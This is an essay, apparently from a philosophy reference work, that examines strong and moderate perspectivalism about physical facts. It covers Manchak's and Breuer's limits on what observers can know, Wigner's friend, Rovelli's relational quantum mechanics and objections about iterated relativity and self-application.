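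They might appeal to the Copernican principle, which says that our region of the universe is typical. The philosopher of physics John Norton doubts that anyone can justify preferring the "reasonable" spacetimes, and *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) endorses his conclusion. Manchak borrows the cosmologist George Ellis's comparison to an ant on top of a Sahara dune that concludes the whole world is made of sand.

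But people are often said to know things that their observations do not guarantee, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. If cosmologists can reason beyond their evidence in a similar way, they might know that there is no chain of wormholes. Manchak's theorem shows that observations and local laws do not settle whether there is one. Whether the answer is unknowable also depends on how far people can trust inferences from a tiny part of the universe to the whole.

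### An observer inside the system

A different limit applies even to observers who can send signals to everything around them. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains that observer. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws involve chance.

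*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) summarises the reasoning. If the observer's own state is the same in two states of the whole system, the observer cannot tell them apart. At least one such pair must exist, because the observer is only part of the system and has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole.

Suppose a machine with a memory of three switches is in a room with two other switches. The room, including the machine, has $2^5 = 32$ possible states, but the memory has only $2^3 = 8$. The machine can register a difference only through its memory, so it can't distinguish all 32 states. If two of its switches copy the two outside it, the memory is different in each of the eight states where both copies are accurate. But in each of the other 24 states, at least one copy is wrong, and the memory is the same as in one of the eight accurate states.

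The argument assumes that what an observer can distinguish at a given moment depends on the observer's physical state at that moment, and that the rest of the system can vary while that state stays the same.

An engineer outside the room could read all five switches, so this limit depends on who is observing. It matters more for the universe as a whole, because no observer is outside it. Even then, Breuer's theorem shows only that every observer misses something. Different observers might miss different things, so there may be no fact that all of them miss. They can pool their records, but the combined records are still only part of the universe, so the theorem applies to them too. If every physical system counts as an observer, as in relational quantum mechanics, all the observers together leave nothing out, but none of them could store the combined result.

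### Whether there is a whole to be ignorant of

Both theorems compare what an observer can detect with a description of something larger. Manchak describes all of A and B, and Breuer describes states of the entire system. Without such a description, there would be nothing for the observer to fail to distinguish. The proofs are still coherent, even though Manchak and Breuer are inside the universe too, because they don't require knowing which spacetime or state is the actual one.

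A critic can reply that the larger description belongs to the model and need not correspond to anything real. Building a model of spacetime, like listing the sixteen states for the office building, means assuming from the start that there is one complete way for things to be. The theorems show that observers cannot fully know such a whole if it exists, and a strong perspectivalist can deny that it exists. The critic might even see the theorems as a reason to deny it, arguing that a difference nobody could detect isn't real. Rovelli has a similar attitude to an absolute reality that nobody can access.

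That last argument is weaker than it looks, because some observers could detect the difference between A and B. As Linford explains, Malament's relation works in only one direction. Every past light cone in A has a counterpart in B, but some in B may have none in A. If A contains no wormholes, for example, someone in B who travelled through one would know that they were not in A. So if there is no fact about which of the two we inhabit, there is also no fact about whether any such traveller exists.

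Strong perspectivalists could say that the wormhole exists relative to the traveller, but that relative to us, the question of whether it exists has no answer. But to say this, they have to talk about how things are relative to someone whose existence is not a fact relative to us.

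## What strong perspectivalism claims

Strong perspectivalists are willing to talk this way, and many are physicists who think quantum theory gives them good reason to. They claim that every fact about physical reality is relative to a perspective. *Relational Observables and Physical Perspectivalism in General Relativity* (2024) points out that this claim does not extend to mathematical structures that are merely available in a theory's formalism. Strong perspectivalists can calculate the squared interval between the lamp's two flashes like anyone else, as long as they don't treat it as a perspective-neutral fact.

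Their main reason comes from a thought experiment in which two people correctly apply quantum theory to the same events but reach descriptions that seem to conflict. It has little to do with the uncounted bricks or undetectable wormholes.

### Alice in the sealed laboratory

Electrons have a property that physicists call spin. A measurement of spin along any direction has only two possible results, such as up or down for the vertical direction and right or left for a horizontal one. Physicists can prepare electrons so that the horizontal measurement always gives "right". If they measure these electrons vertically instead, about half turn out up and half down, and quantum theory does not predict which. Such an electron is in a superposition of up and down:

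$$|\text{right}\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{up}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{down}\rangle.$$

The angled brackets just hold the names of states. Squaring the number in front of each state gives the probability of that result, which is 1/2 here.

A thousand electrons in this superposition never give "left" in a horizontal measurement. If half of them had been up all along and the other half down, about 500 would give "left", because electrons of either kind do so half the time. Physicists call this effect interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* stresses that nobody ever sees a superposition. Every measurement has a single result, and the superposition affects only how often the different results occur.

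Now suppose that Alice is in a sealed laboratory with one of these electrons. She measures its vertical spin, sees "up", and from then on describes the electron as up. Bob is outside. He knows what Alice planned to do, but he has no contact with the laboratory, and he treats everything in it, including Alice, as one large quantum system. If the electron had started out up, Alice would have seen "up", and if it had started out down, she would have seen "down". The basic equation of quantum theory is linear, which means that a superposition of two starting states develops into the same superposition of the two outcomes. Bob therefore writes

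$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{up, Alice saw up}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{down, Alice saw down}\rangle.$$

Alice has seen one result, but Bob's description includes both possible results without singling out either as the one that occurred. The physicist Eugene Wigner published this puzzle in 1961, with himself in Bob's position and a friend in Alice's, so physicists call it Wigner's friend.

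Adlam explains why Bob's superposition can't only reflect his ignorance of what Alice saw if quantum theory applies to the entire laboratory. In principle, Bob could do to the laboratory what the horizontal measurement does to a single electron. The result would be either "plus", which corresponds to the state he wrote down, or "minus", which corresponds to the same state with a minus sign in the middle. If the laboratory is in either the state "up, Alice saw up" or the state "down, Alice saw down", the probability of plus is $(1/\sqrt2)^2 = 1/2$. If it is in Bob's superposition, the two parts reinforce each other for plus, which gives a probability of $(1/2 + 1/2)^2 = 1$, and cancel out for minus, which gives $(1/2 - 1/2)^2 = 0$.

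| What Bob measures | If the laboratory is in one of the two states and Bob doesn't know which | If it is in Bob's superposition |
|---|---|---|
| The electron's vertical spin | Up half the time, down half the time | The same |
| Whether Alice's record matches the electron | It always does | It always does |
| Plus or minus, for the whole laboratory | Plus half the time, minus half the time | Always plus |

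Bob could not tell these possibilities apart by opening the door and asking Alice what she saw, but he could by repeating the plus-or-minus test enough times. His superposition is therefore a prediction about how the laboratory will behave, not just a record of what he hasn't been told.

Nobody has done this test on a person, so the prediction about Alice extrapolates from much smaller things. Large objects constantly interact with air and light, which makes interference between their states extremely hard to detect. Physicists call this process decoherence.

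### Why Rovelli thinks both are right

Rovelli introduced his interpretation in *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (1996), where he argued that Alice and Bob both describe the events correctly. He assumed that all physical systems are equivalent, so if Alice can give a quantum description of an electron, Bob can give one of Alice and the electron together. He also assumed that quantum theory is complete, at least for the experiments physicists can do at present, so there are no further facts that its descriptions leave out.

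People who reject the equivalence of all systems can say that something in the laboratory destroys the superposition. Some physicists think large objects do this, and Wigner thought consciousness did. Bob's test would then sometimes give minus, so experiments could settle the question, and Rovelli expects them to confirm quantum theory. The claim that Bob is right and Alice is wrong is even harder to defend. Someone outside could describe every measurement the way Bob describes hers, so if the claim were true, no experiment would ever have had a result, including the ones from which physicists learned quantum theory.

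Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation accept Bob's description and say that both results happen, each in its own branch of the world. On this view the result is relative to a branch, but the universal quantum state, which contains all the branches, is not relative to anything. Rovelli objects that many versions of this view have to single out certain systems to define the branches, which conflicts with his assumption that all systems are equivalent.

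The completeness assumption is the more vulnerable of the two. Bob's test would show that the laboratory is not simply in one of two quantum states, but there could still be a plain fact about what Alice saw, because something else could be responsible for the interference. In the physicist David Bohm's theory, for example, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their movements. Rovelli replies that there is no physical evidence that quantum theory leaves anything out. He suspects that people believe it does because they assume reality must be the same for everybody, which is the assumption he wants to question. This is a fair reason not to take that assumption for granted, but not evidence against it.

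If both assumptions are true, the electron's spin is up relative to Alice and has no definite value relative to Bob. Rovelli thinks every changeable property of a physical system is relative in this way, as velocity is. He uses "observer" as physicists do when they talk about motion, and says an observer "can be a table lamp".

In relational quantum mechanics, a system's properties take on values only when it acts on another system, and only relative to that other system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radioactive atom surrounded by Geiger counters. Before a counter clicks, there is no fact about where the emitted particle is relative to the counters. There may be a fact about where it is relative to an air molecule it hit on the way, but this makes no difference to which counter is likely to click.

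### A question without meaning

*Tractatus Quanticus* (Covoni and Rovelli, 2025) sets out the position in numbered propositions modelled on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*. It opens by qualifying Wittgenstein's first claim, that the world is everything that is the case: "The world is everything that is the case from some perspective."

Covoni and Rovelli deny that the facts from all the perspectives make up one large world. No perspective contains the collection of all perspectives, so they do not count the collection as part of reality. Unlike Leibniz's monads, which all represented a single universe, these perspectives have no universe in common.

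Covoni and Rovelli say that whether an absolute reality exists is "a question without meaning", which is not quite the same as saying that it doesn't exist. They compare it to asking for an object's velocity without saying relative to what. But this comparison supports only part of their conclusion. The velocity question becomes meaningful once someone adds "relative to the road", and its answer is then true for everyone. To rule out all perspective-neutral facts, they need to show that answers of this kind are relative too.

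Covoni and Rovelli also apply the idea more widely than Rovelli did in 1996, when he was concerned with changeable properties such as spin and position. Riedel (2023), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics, Quantum Relativism, and the Iteration of Relativity*, notes that in the earlier interpretation, the general framework of quantum theory and the interpretation's own principles are valid for everyone. If laws of nature count as facts about physical reality, that version is slightly weaker than strong perspectivalism. Covoni and Rovelli remove this exception by saying that the rules of physics are part of our knowledge and therefore also perspectival. The Wigner's friend thought experiment does not support this step, because Alice and Bob use the same rules. The step seems to rely instead on the inference from how people know something to what they know, which is the weak point of the argument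 from limited access.

Di Biagio and Rovelli (2026), in *Relative Information, Relative Facts*, offer a more precise definition of a relative fact. One variable is a fact relative to another if the value of the second would fix the value of the first with certainty. If Alice writes her result in a notebook, Bob gives a probability of 1/2 to "spin up, notebook says up", 1/2 to "spin down, notebook says down", and zero to any mismatch. So

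$$P(\text{up} \mid \text{notebook says up}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2} = 1.$$

The spin is a fact relative to the notebook but not yet relative to Bob. On this account, a perspective belongs to a set of variables that can all have definite values together, rather than to a whole system. An electron's vertical and horizontal spin cannot both be definite at once, so the electron as a whole has no perspective, but its vertical spin does.

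Di Biagio and Rovelli also apply the definition to everyday life. If Mary knows whether Robert is at home or in his office and we don't, then his location is a fact relative to Mary and not relative to us. Most people would say that Robert is in one place or the other and we don't know which, so the definition seems to erase the difference between what is the case and what someone knows. Covoni and Rovelli accept this difference in ordinary cases, where quantum effects are negligible, but they think it presupposes absolute facts and doesn't hold in general. The definition gives a meaning to the claim that facts are relative, but the argument for that claim still depends on Rovelli's two assumptions.

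### Agents instead of lamps

Other physicists agree that measurement results are relative but do not think a lamp or an electron's spin can have a perspective. In QBism, which Christopher Fuchs and others developed, a quantum state expresses what a particular agent expects to experience. Bob uses the superposition he assigns to bet on what will happen to him, not to describe what Alice saw. QBists don't usually deny that a world exists outside the agent, but they do not think a quantum state describes it.

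Časlav Brukner also ties facts to observers. Riedel quotes him as writing that "there are no facts of the world per se ...". Brukner has argued that a qubit, a quantum system with just two distinguishable states, is not an observer. Di Biagio and Rovelli agree, because observers need stable records and a way to communicate them. But they think having a perspective requires much less, and that QBism and similar views deal with a special case that interests humans.

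The disagreement affects what can be said about the universe before life. For Rovelli, there could be relative facts then, for example when an atom decayed in a rock and the particle it emitted struck a nearby crystal. If relative facts require agents, there were none at that time. Someone who holds this view must either accept that nothing definite happened then or say that quantum theory is a tool for agents and does not directly describe the early universe. Adlam suggests that versions limited to conscious perspectives may be a new form of idealism.

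### Independent of minds but not shared

In Rovelli's version, facts do not depend on minds. A particle can have a position relative to a crystal whether or not anyone perceives it. Covoni and Rovelli say that a person's knowledge does not create the world. They treat knowledge as a physical correlation between a brain and whatever the person knows about, so other systems can interact with that correlation as they can with anything else.

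Strong perspectivalism gives up a single world common to all perspectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as giving up a strong form of realism, on which every property of every system has one value at all times, while keeping a weaker form, on which the world exists regardless of what anyone thinks. Alice is sure that she saw "up", but relative to Bob that is only one of two terms in a superposition. According to the encyclopedia, every claim of present-day science about particular events could likewise be just one term in a superposition relative to some observer outside our community.

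Nobody would notice this in everyday life. If Bob enters the laboratory, measures the electron and reads Alice's notebook, he will find that his result matches the one she recorded, as the second row of the table shows. It remains an open question whether this agreement is enough to connect their perspectives.

Rovelli's view is almost the reverse of Berkeley's idealism. Berkeley thought that objects exist only in minds, but that everyone lives in one world because God perceives every object. For Rovelli, facts do not depend on minds and do not combine into one world. Adlam points out that an idealist could hardly accept that any physical system can have a perspective, since nobody perceives how things are relative to a rock.

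Cultural relativism is the view that what is true or right depends on a culture's standards, so the crystalline spheres could have been real for the ancient Greeks. Alice and Bob may share a culture and all their standards, including the same textbook of quantum theory, yet differ because Alice has interacted with the electron and Bob hasn't. Neither can change that by adopting other beliefs. Cultural relativists also usually assume that there are facts about what each culture accepts, which an anthropologist from a third culture could discover. In Rovelli's interpretation, even the corresponding facts about Alice are relative.

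### What is so relative to Alice

"Relative to Alice, the spin was up" is a second-order fact. One might expect it to be true for everyone, including Bob, even though he doesn't know it yet. Rovelli denies this. His reasoning, which Riedel reconstructs in detail, goes as follows:

1. The changeable properties of any physical system have values only relative to some other system.
2. Alice and the electron together make up a physical system, and whether the spin is up relative to Alice is one of that system's changeable properties.
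3. So it has a value only relative to some other system, such as Bob.
4. Alice, the electron and Bob also make up a system, so what is the case relative to Alice, relative to Bob, has a value only relative to someone else, such as Carol.

The same reasoning applies to Carol, and repeating it never establishes a fact that holds for everyone. This is called the iteration of relativity. Before Bob enters the laboratory, he can say that the spin has *some* value relative to Alice, which for him means that he is certain to find a match if he compares her record with the electron. He can't say which value it has, and on Rovelli's view there is no further fact, outside every perspective, that he is missing.

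In special relativity, specifying a perspective once is enough, since it is true for everyone that the time between the lamp's flashes is 4 seconds relative to the ship. In relational quantum mechanics, adding "relative to Alice" produces another claim that needs a perspective, and adding "relative to Bob" to that claim does the same. *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States* makes this point about comparisons between perspectives, which make sense only relative to some system because they require a further quantum interaction.

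According to Riedel, the iteration lets Rovelli explain how Bob can find out about Alice's result. If the result relative to Alice is a property of Alice and the electron, Bob can measure it as he measures anything else. If it were an absolute fact, something extra would have to guarantee that what Bob finds matches it.

Rovelli's view also addresses the worry that Alice might have seen "up" while Bob finds her reporting "down". For Rovelli, it is meaningless to ask whether their results agree in an absolute sense, but they do agree relative to an observer. If two friends in the laboratory both measure the spin, Bob's superposition has one term in which both saw "up", another in which both saw "down", and none in which they differ. Adlam and others doubt that scientists can do without asking whether results agree absolutely.

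The second step of the argument is open to challenge. Bob can learn about Alice's result only by interacting with her or the electron, but as with Stove's oysters, that doesn't show that the result itself depends on him. Riedel points out that Bob measures the state of Alice and the electron when he enters, not what happened between them earlier. Someone could say that the later state is relative to Bob, but that what happened earlier relative to Alice is an absolute fact. The quantum description would then be incomplete, so anyone who assumes that it is complete cannot give this reply.

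Rovelli himself tried something similar with Adlam in *Information is Physical* (2022), which proposed adding a postulate that links what Bob finds to what Alice saw. But Di Biagio and Rovelli (2026) accept that relativity iterates. They think the infinite regress appears only when someone demands a truth outside every perspective, and that such a truth would have no empirical content.

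## Whether strong perspectivalism can be stated consistently

If every fact holds only relative to a perspective, strong perspectivalists need a perspective for every claim they make about the physical world, including claims about how little they know and perhaps the claim that all facts are relative.

### Something my perspective misses

Adlam tests strong perspectivalism with a sentence she calls C: "There are features of reality which my perspective fails to grasp." Almost everyone accepts C, and people who come to perspectivalism out of humility have more reason than most to accept it. If C is true, it is a fact about physical reality, so a strong perspectivalist has to say which perspective that fact is relative to. Suppose Bob says C while he waits outside Alice's sealed laboratory.

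Adlam argues that C can't be relative to Bob, because it is about features of reality outside his perspective. If C is instead relative to another system, such as Alice, then Alice's perspective must include facts about what Bob's perspective contains. That requires a systematic connection between the two perspectives, and the existence of this connection looks like a fact that isn't relative to anyone. A strong perspectivalist could say that the connection exists only relative to a third system, Carol. But then it is not a fact relative to Alice that she has any access to Bob's perspective, so C is not a fact relative to her either. Adding a fourth system raises the same problem again.

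The first step isn't justified if Bob's perspective is simply what he knows. Ana, in the street, knows that the office building has a back she can't see, so she knows she is missing something without knowing what it is. Similarly, Bob knows that Alice has a result without knowing what it is. Covoni and Rovelli draw this distinction between knowing *that* someone has information and knowing *what* the information is. But for strong perspectivalists, a perspective is also whatever is the case relative to a system, so if C means that something is the case but not relative to Bob, C can't be true relative to Bob.

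In the second step, Adlam also leaves out the possibility that the connection between Alice and Bob exists relative to Alice herself. Rovelli's early work doesn't allow this because, as Riedel notes, he thought there was "no meaning in being correlated with oneself". Covoni and Rovelli do let a perspective include facts about itself, but they add that every perspective has a blind spot, namely the physical variables that embody it. Alice's connection with Bob involves those variables, so her perspective probably could not include all of it.

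Bob might instead infer by symmetry that he misses things, since he can see that other people do. Adlam replies that this inference makes sense only if Bob regards other people's perspectives as just as real as his own, and that their being equally real would be a perspective-neutral fact about perspectives.

Bob may not need to assume so much. Relative to him, other people are physical systems with limited senses and memories, and so is his own body. He can conclude that he has similar limits without taking a position on how things are outside his perspective. Adlam's point is a more serious problem for the case for strong perspectivalism, because Rovelli's original argument assumed that all physical systems are equivalent. Covoni and Rovelli likewise write that "No perspective stands out above the rest." If that is true only relative to some perspectives, there may be others relative to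 which one perspective does stand out.

### Wider than anyone's information

Covoni and Rovelli themselves affirm something close to C. They write that "reality is wider than the information we have about it", and that lacking information about something is different from knowing that it isn't there. But they also deny that all the perspectives make up one large world, so they seem to both affirm and deny that there is a larger reality.

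They can say both if "wider" means that there is always more to learn. Quantum theory gives them a reason to think so. Suppose Bob knows an electron's vertical spin, which is as much as he can know about its spin at one time. If he now measures its horizontal spin, he learns something new, but what he knew about the vertical spin is out of date. He could go on like this forever, but he would never be working through a fixed list of facts. Covoni and Rovelli add that people don't even have a fixed list of possibilities for what they don't know. Ana did have one in the example of the office building with sixteen possible states, so she could say exactly how many she had not ruled out.

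The idea that reality does not form a complete whole also has independent support. Lipman (2023), in *Standpoints*, mentions the philosopher Patrick Grim, who argued from logical paradoxes such as the Liar ("This sentence is false") that there is no totality of facts. Grim's conclusion makes denying a totality more respectable, but it doesn't show that any fact is relative, since a world with no totality of facts could still be the same for everyone.

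However, this interpretation preserves only part of what people usually mean by C. Suppose someone erases every trace of Alice's result before Bob can learn it. Most people would say that she saw something and that Bob will never know what it was. Covoni and Rovelli write that "The limits of my information are the limits of my world", so they can't say this from Bob's perspective. They can consistently say that Bob will always have more to learn, but not that there are facts he can never learn.

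### Applying the claim to itself

Plato's *Theaetetus* contains a much older objection to the idea that everything is relative. Protagoras held that whatever seems true to someone is true for that person. Socrates points out that most people think Protagoras is wrong, so by his own account his view is false for them. Protagoras can answer that it is still true for him, which is consistent but gives nobody else a reason to agree with him.

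Strong perspectivalists are in a better position, because their perspectives are physical and do not depend on opinions, so Adlam's disbelief does not make strong perspectivalism false relative to her. To show that it is false relative to something, a critic would have to describe a physical system relative to which some facts are absolute, and it is hard to say what such a system would be like.

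The American philosopher Paul Boghossian turned the objection into a dilemma in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). Suppose a relativist says that there were dinosaurs only relative to a theory we accept. Boghossian asks whether it is absolutely true that, relative to this theory, there were dinosaurs. If it is, there are absolute facts. If it isn't, the relativist has to say that relative to a theory we accept, there is a theory we accept relative to which there were dinosaurs, and so on without end. Boghossian objects that people who say there were dinosaurs don't mean an infinitely long claim, which they couldn't understand anyway.

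Some strong perspectivalists might accept the first side of the dilemma and say that their thesis is a philosophical claim about physical facts, not itself a physical fact. Covoni and Rovelli don't make this argument. They call their whole account "just a perspective on perspectives" and recommend it as a useful set of concepts that later learning may change. This avoids contradiction, but it also means that someone who finds other concepts more useful isn't mistaken.

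Exempting the thesis from its own scope would not be enough. "Relative to Alice, the spin is up" is about an electron and a person, so it is a physical claim. If it is absolutely true, strong perspectivalism is false, so defenders must say that it too is true only relative to a perspective, and the same goes for each further claim of this kind. They therefore have to explain how an endless series of relativisations can be harmless.

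### Always one more system

Physicists usually think of relative facts as relations, such as a car's speed relative to the road. Riedel calls this view relationalism. Rovelli often describes his own interpretation in these terms, saying that all variable properties are relations between two systems.

Riedel argues that relationalism cannot be combined with unlimited iteration of relativity. His argument goes like this:

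1. For a relationalist, a fact has to hold absolutely once the claim names everything it depends on.
2. With unlimited iteration, no claim about the electron's spin holds absolutely, however many systems it names.
3. So nothing is the case about the spin, or about any other changeable property of anything.

An infinite list of systems would not help, because the systems on it together make up another system, whose changeable properties are also relative. And if each system can appear only once, as Rovelli was at first inclined to think, a sealed laboratory containing finitely many things would run out of systems. Riedel points out that nothing inside the laboratory could then have any changeable property.

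A strong perspectivalist who wants to keep unlimited iteration has to reject the first step and accept what Riedel calls perspectival facts. On this view, the fact that the spin is up contains no hidden reference to Alice, but it obtains from some perspectives and not from others. A. W. Moore rejected a similar view, that the fact that makes "It is humid today" true obtains only today.

Perspectival facts answer part of Boghossian's objection. When Alice says "The spin is up", she means something short that she can easily understand. The endless series is about where the fact obtains, and she doesn't have to mention it.

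Whether the series is harmless depends on whether each step needs the next one. If snow is white, it is true that snow is white, it is true that this is true, and so on, but the colour of the snow doesn't depend on the later steps. That endless series is harmless. A series is harmful if each step needs the next one before it can be the case, as when everyone in a queue is willing to lend money only after borrowing it from the person behind. Strong perspectivalists need their series to be like the one about snow, which it is if the spin is already up from Alice's perspective, independently of Bob's and Carol's. But then it seems that the spin simply is up from her perspective, which is what unlimited iteration forbids.

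### Circles and nested observers

Covoni and Rovelli answer the regress by claiming that "There is nothing wrong in circularity." Bob can explain Alice's perspective as a set of physical correlations between her brain and other things, and Alice can explain Bob's in the same way. Neither perspective is the foundation for the other. They think the regress begins only when people try to escape the circle by looking for larger and larger perspectives, which amounts to asking for information that no physical thing carries. Someone speaking from within a perspective doesn't need to start the regress. For example, a person in Lisbon can say "It's raining" and be right without first working out how to specify where they are.

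They also cite a precedent from mathematics. In standard set theory, no set can be a member of itself. The logician Peter Aczel developed an alternative in which sets can be drawn as dots, with arrows from each set to its members. For every drawing, there is exactly one way to match the dots to sets. A single dot with an arrow back to itself stands for a set whose only member is itself. So a circular definition can be precise and consistent. But Aczel's theorem holds without qualification in his theory, so the example doesn't show that the truth of a claim can be relative in a circular way.

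It is also unclear what settles which perspective a speaker is in. Riedel considers his experience of typing at a computer and feeling a little confused. If his experience depends on the state of his body, and his body has states only relative to other systems, then whether he is having the experience is also relative. He asks who it is relative to. If it can be relative to either him or his neighbour, the two cases presumably feel the same. Alice can't settle which perspective she is in by appealing to how things are for her if that is also relative. If she replies that she just sees "up" and needs no further fact, she gives her experience a special role, but Covoni and Rovelli insist that perspectives are not about minds.

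In *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, the physicist Hervé Zwirn does give experience a special role, and he uses it to limit the regress. For him, only beings that perceive are observers. The number of times a claim has to be relativised is then the number of nested observers minus one. Alice doesn't have to relativise a claim about her own result. Bob has to relativise a claim about Alice's result once, and a claim about what Alice heard about Charlie's result twice. Zwirn thinks even the setting is relative, so Alice may, from her own perspective, never have entered the laboratory where Bob takes her to be.

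On this account, nobody has to say or understand anything infinitely long, which answers that part of Boghossian's objection. It doesn't limit the facts, though, because a fourth person can always talk about Bob. Rovelli can't use this account, because he lets a table lamp be an observer and so has no natural place to stop counting observers.

### Separate realities, or one that does not cohere

Even if the regress is harmless, strong perspectivalists still have to explain how perspectival facts fit into reality. From Alice's perspective, the electron's spin has a definite value. From Bob's perspective, it doesn't. Riedel applies an analysis by the philosopher Kit Fine, who argued in *Tense and Reality* (2005) that anyone who believes in such facts has to give up at least one of three principles:

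- No perspective is privileged.
- The facts that make up reality do not contradict each other.
- What reality consists of is not itself relative to a perspective.

Without the first principle, one could say that only Alice's perspective shows how things really are. Strong perspectivalists think all perspectives have equal standing, so they have to give up one of the other two principles.

If they give up the third, they get what Fine called external relativism. On this view, Alice and Bob have no common world, because reality itself differs from one standpoint to another. Alice's reality includes a definite spin, and Bob's does not. Some philosophers find this unintelligible, and it is hard to explain how "reality relative to Bob" differs from what Bob knows. Others object that it leaves the facts that hold relative to other people outside one's own reality.

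Giving up the second principle leads to fragmentalism, the view that a common world includes both Alice's fact and Bob's, but in different fragments. Each fragment is consistent, but nobody can combine them into a consistent whole.

Quantum perspectivalists disagree about whether to adopt fragmentalism. According to Riedel (2026), the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks recommends it, while Richard Healey thinks it involves no relative facts. Riedel's *Quantum Relativism* concludes that unlimited iteration is possible only if the composition of reality is itself relative. This is to be expected, because otherwise, if reality contains a fragment in which the spin is up for Alice, the existence of that fragment is not a relative fact, and the iteration stops there.

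Fine conceded that both options seem to need a distinction between many particular realities and one "über-reality" that includes them all, and that this distinction is very hard to explain. An über-reality also looks very much like the collection of all perspectives, which Covoni and Rovelli say is not part of reality.

### Moving between standpoints

Lipman has worked out how to reason consistently about a world like this. On the view he studies, everything that is the case is the case relative to some standpoint, such as a time, a reference frame or a person. He also assumes that if something is the case relative to a standpoint, then it is the case. Suppose Lucy is sitting at noon and not sitting at one o'clock. Given his assumption, it is also a fact that she is sitting and a fact that she is not sitting. A description of what she does at each time leaves out these two facts, and a description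 that included both would contradict itself. So no consistent description can include everything.

To avoid the contradiction, Lipman distinguishes two kinds of valid reasoning: ordinary deductions, which stay within one standpoint, and standpoint shifts, which move to another. One may shift from "Lucy is sitting at noon" to "Lucy is sitting", and from "Lucy is not sitting at one o'clock" to "Lucy is not sitting". But one may not join the results of two shifts with "and", so it never follows that Lucy both is and isn't sitting.

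On this view there is a common world, but it is disunified. People can adopt its standpoints one at a time but never all at once. They can still disagree, because some claims are false from every standpoint. Lipman suggests that people in philosophical discussions should reject only those claims.

His framework, which he illustrates mainly with time, shows that someone can believe in perspectival facts without contradiction. But it doesn't provide for unlimited iteration. In Lipman's formal rules, a claim of the form "relative to $a$, it is the case that $A$", which he writes as $@_a[A]$, obeys the following condition:

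$$@_a[A] \text{ is true at } w \text{ when } a \text{ is a standpoint from } w \text{ and } A \text{ is true at } a.$$

The last part of the condition does not mention $w$. So if Alice counts as a standpoint from both Bob's perspective and Carol's, their perspectives must agree about what is the case relative to Alice, which Rovelli denies. A strong perspectivalist could stop the iteration there and accept that second-order facts are the same for everyone, as they are in special relativity. However, Riedel has a separate argument that quantum theory makes this difficult.

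Alternatively, one could change the rules and treat "Alice relative to Bob" and "Alice relative to Carol" as two different standpoints, where different things may be the case. This would give a consistent model of unlimited iteration. But the model would still be a single list of standpoints and what is the case at each, and strong perspectivalists would have to say from whose standpoint the list is given. Lipman faces a similar question about his diagram of what is the case at different times, and he answers that he is offering it from all the standpoints at once.

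### A perspective as an index

Zwirn's answer is different and comes from convivial solipsism, his own interpretation of quantum theory. In this interpretation, a measurement happens when an observer's perception randomly selects one of the possible results in a superposition, and it is not a physical process. Zwirn calls the view solipsism because nobody has direct access to anyone else's perspective, not because he thinks only one mind exists. It is "convivial" because what people hear from others is consistent with what they have seen themselves.

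Zwirn (2026), in *Reading Convivial Solipsism*, argues that many objections to relative facts treat a perspective as a thing that an observer owns. He thinks it is an index that must be specified before a statement can be true or false. For example, "Bob feels pain" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a perspective. Bob feels pain from his own perspective, while from Alice's he appears to be in pain. On this view, it is a mistake to look for Bob's perspective as an object within Alice's. Covoni and Rovelli, by contrast, hold that every perspective is a physical fact from every other perspective.

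If perspectives are indices, the contradiction that worried Fine does not arise. Suppose Wigner's friend sees "up" from the friend's own perspective, but from Wigner's perspective the friend reports "down". These statements contradict each other only without their indices. Zwirn compares this to Alice saying "I am tired" and Bob saying "I am not tired", but recognises that the comparison is limited. A third person can report that Alice is tired and Bob is not, which is a fact about a world they all share. In convivial solipsism, no observer can make the corresponding report about Wigner and his friend, and the two have no common world of results.

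A central claim of the interpretation is that the two results may differ, so someone must be able to state it. Zwirn assigns this task to a "Modeller", a theorist who compares statements from different perspectives without removing their indices. The obvious objection is that the Modeller has a view from nowhere. Zwirn replies that the Modeller is a role in the theory, not an observer, and that nobody could use the comparisons to find out what really happened. He adds that the theory requires comparing only a limited number of perspectives at a time, and he takes no position on whether there is a complete table of everyone's results.

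These restrictions keep the Modeller from knowing everything, but they don't settle whether what the Modeller says is true. Zwirn allows two interpretations of the Modeller's comparisons. If they are only bookkeeping, the theory doesn't really assert that Wigner and his friend can have different results. If they describe how different observers' realities are related, then some of them are true, and not relative to any observer, because the Modeller isn't one. Someone who accepts the second interpretation can still hold that every result anyone experiences is relative to a perspective, but has to admit perspective-neutral facts about what those results are.

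## What moderate perspectivalism claims

Adlam defines moderate perspectivalism as the view that empirically meaningful facts hold relative to a physical perspective, but that there may also be neutral facts. She expects these neutral facts to be mostly quite abstract and to have no direct empirical content. Someone who thinks that every result people experience is relative, but that some facts about those results are not, is therefore a moderate perspectivalist.

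Strong perspectivalists also relativise empirically meaningful facts, so the two positions conflict only when someone claims that there are neutral facts, not just that there may be. Adlam makes this stronger claim because she thinks physics already presupposes some neutral facts.

### What an observer could experience

An empirically meaningful fact describes the world in terms of what a realistic observer could directly experience, whether or not one is present. The colour of a rock on a lifeless planet counts, because someone standing beside it could see it. The word "realistic" excludes imaginary observers who can survey all of spacetime at once.

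On this definition, distances, durations, the direction of an electron's spin and measurement results are all relative. Adlam's neutral facts include the geometry of spacetime and how perspectives relate to each other. She expects such facts to be abstract because any description of how something looks or registers involves a possible observer. If we remove everything that varies between possible observers, we are left mostly with relations and numbers, like the squared interval between the lamp's two flashes.

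Whether a fact is neutral doesn't determine whether anyone can know it. The geometry of special relativity is neutral, and any physics student can learn it. How long a particular raindrop took to fall in the year 1500 is a relative fact, but nobody will ever know it.

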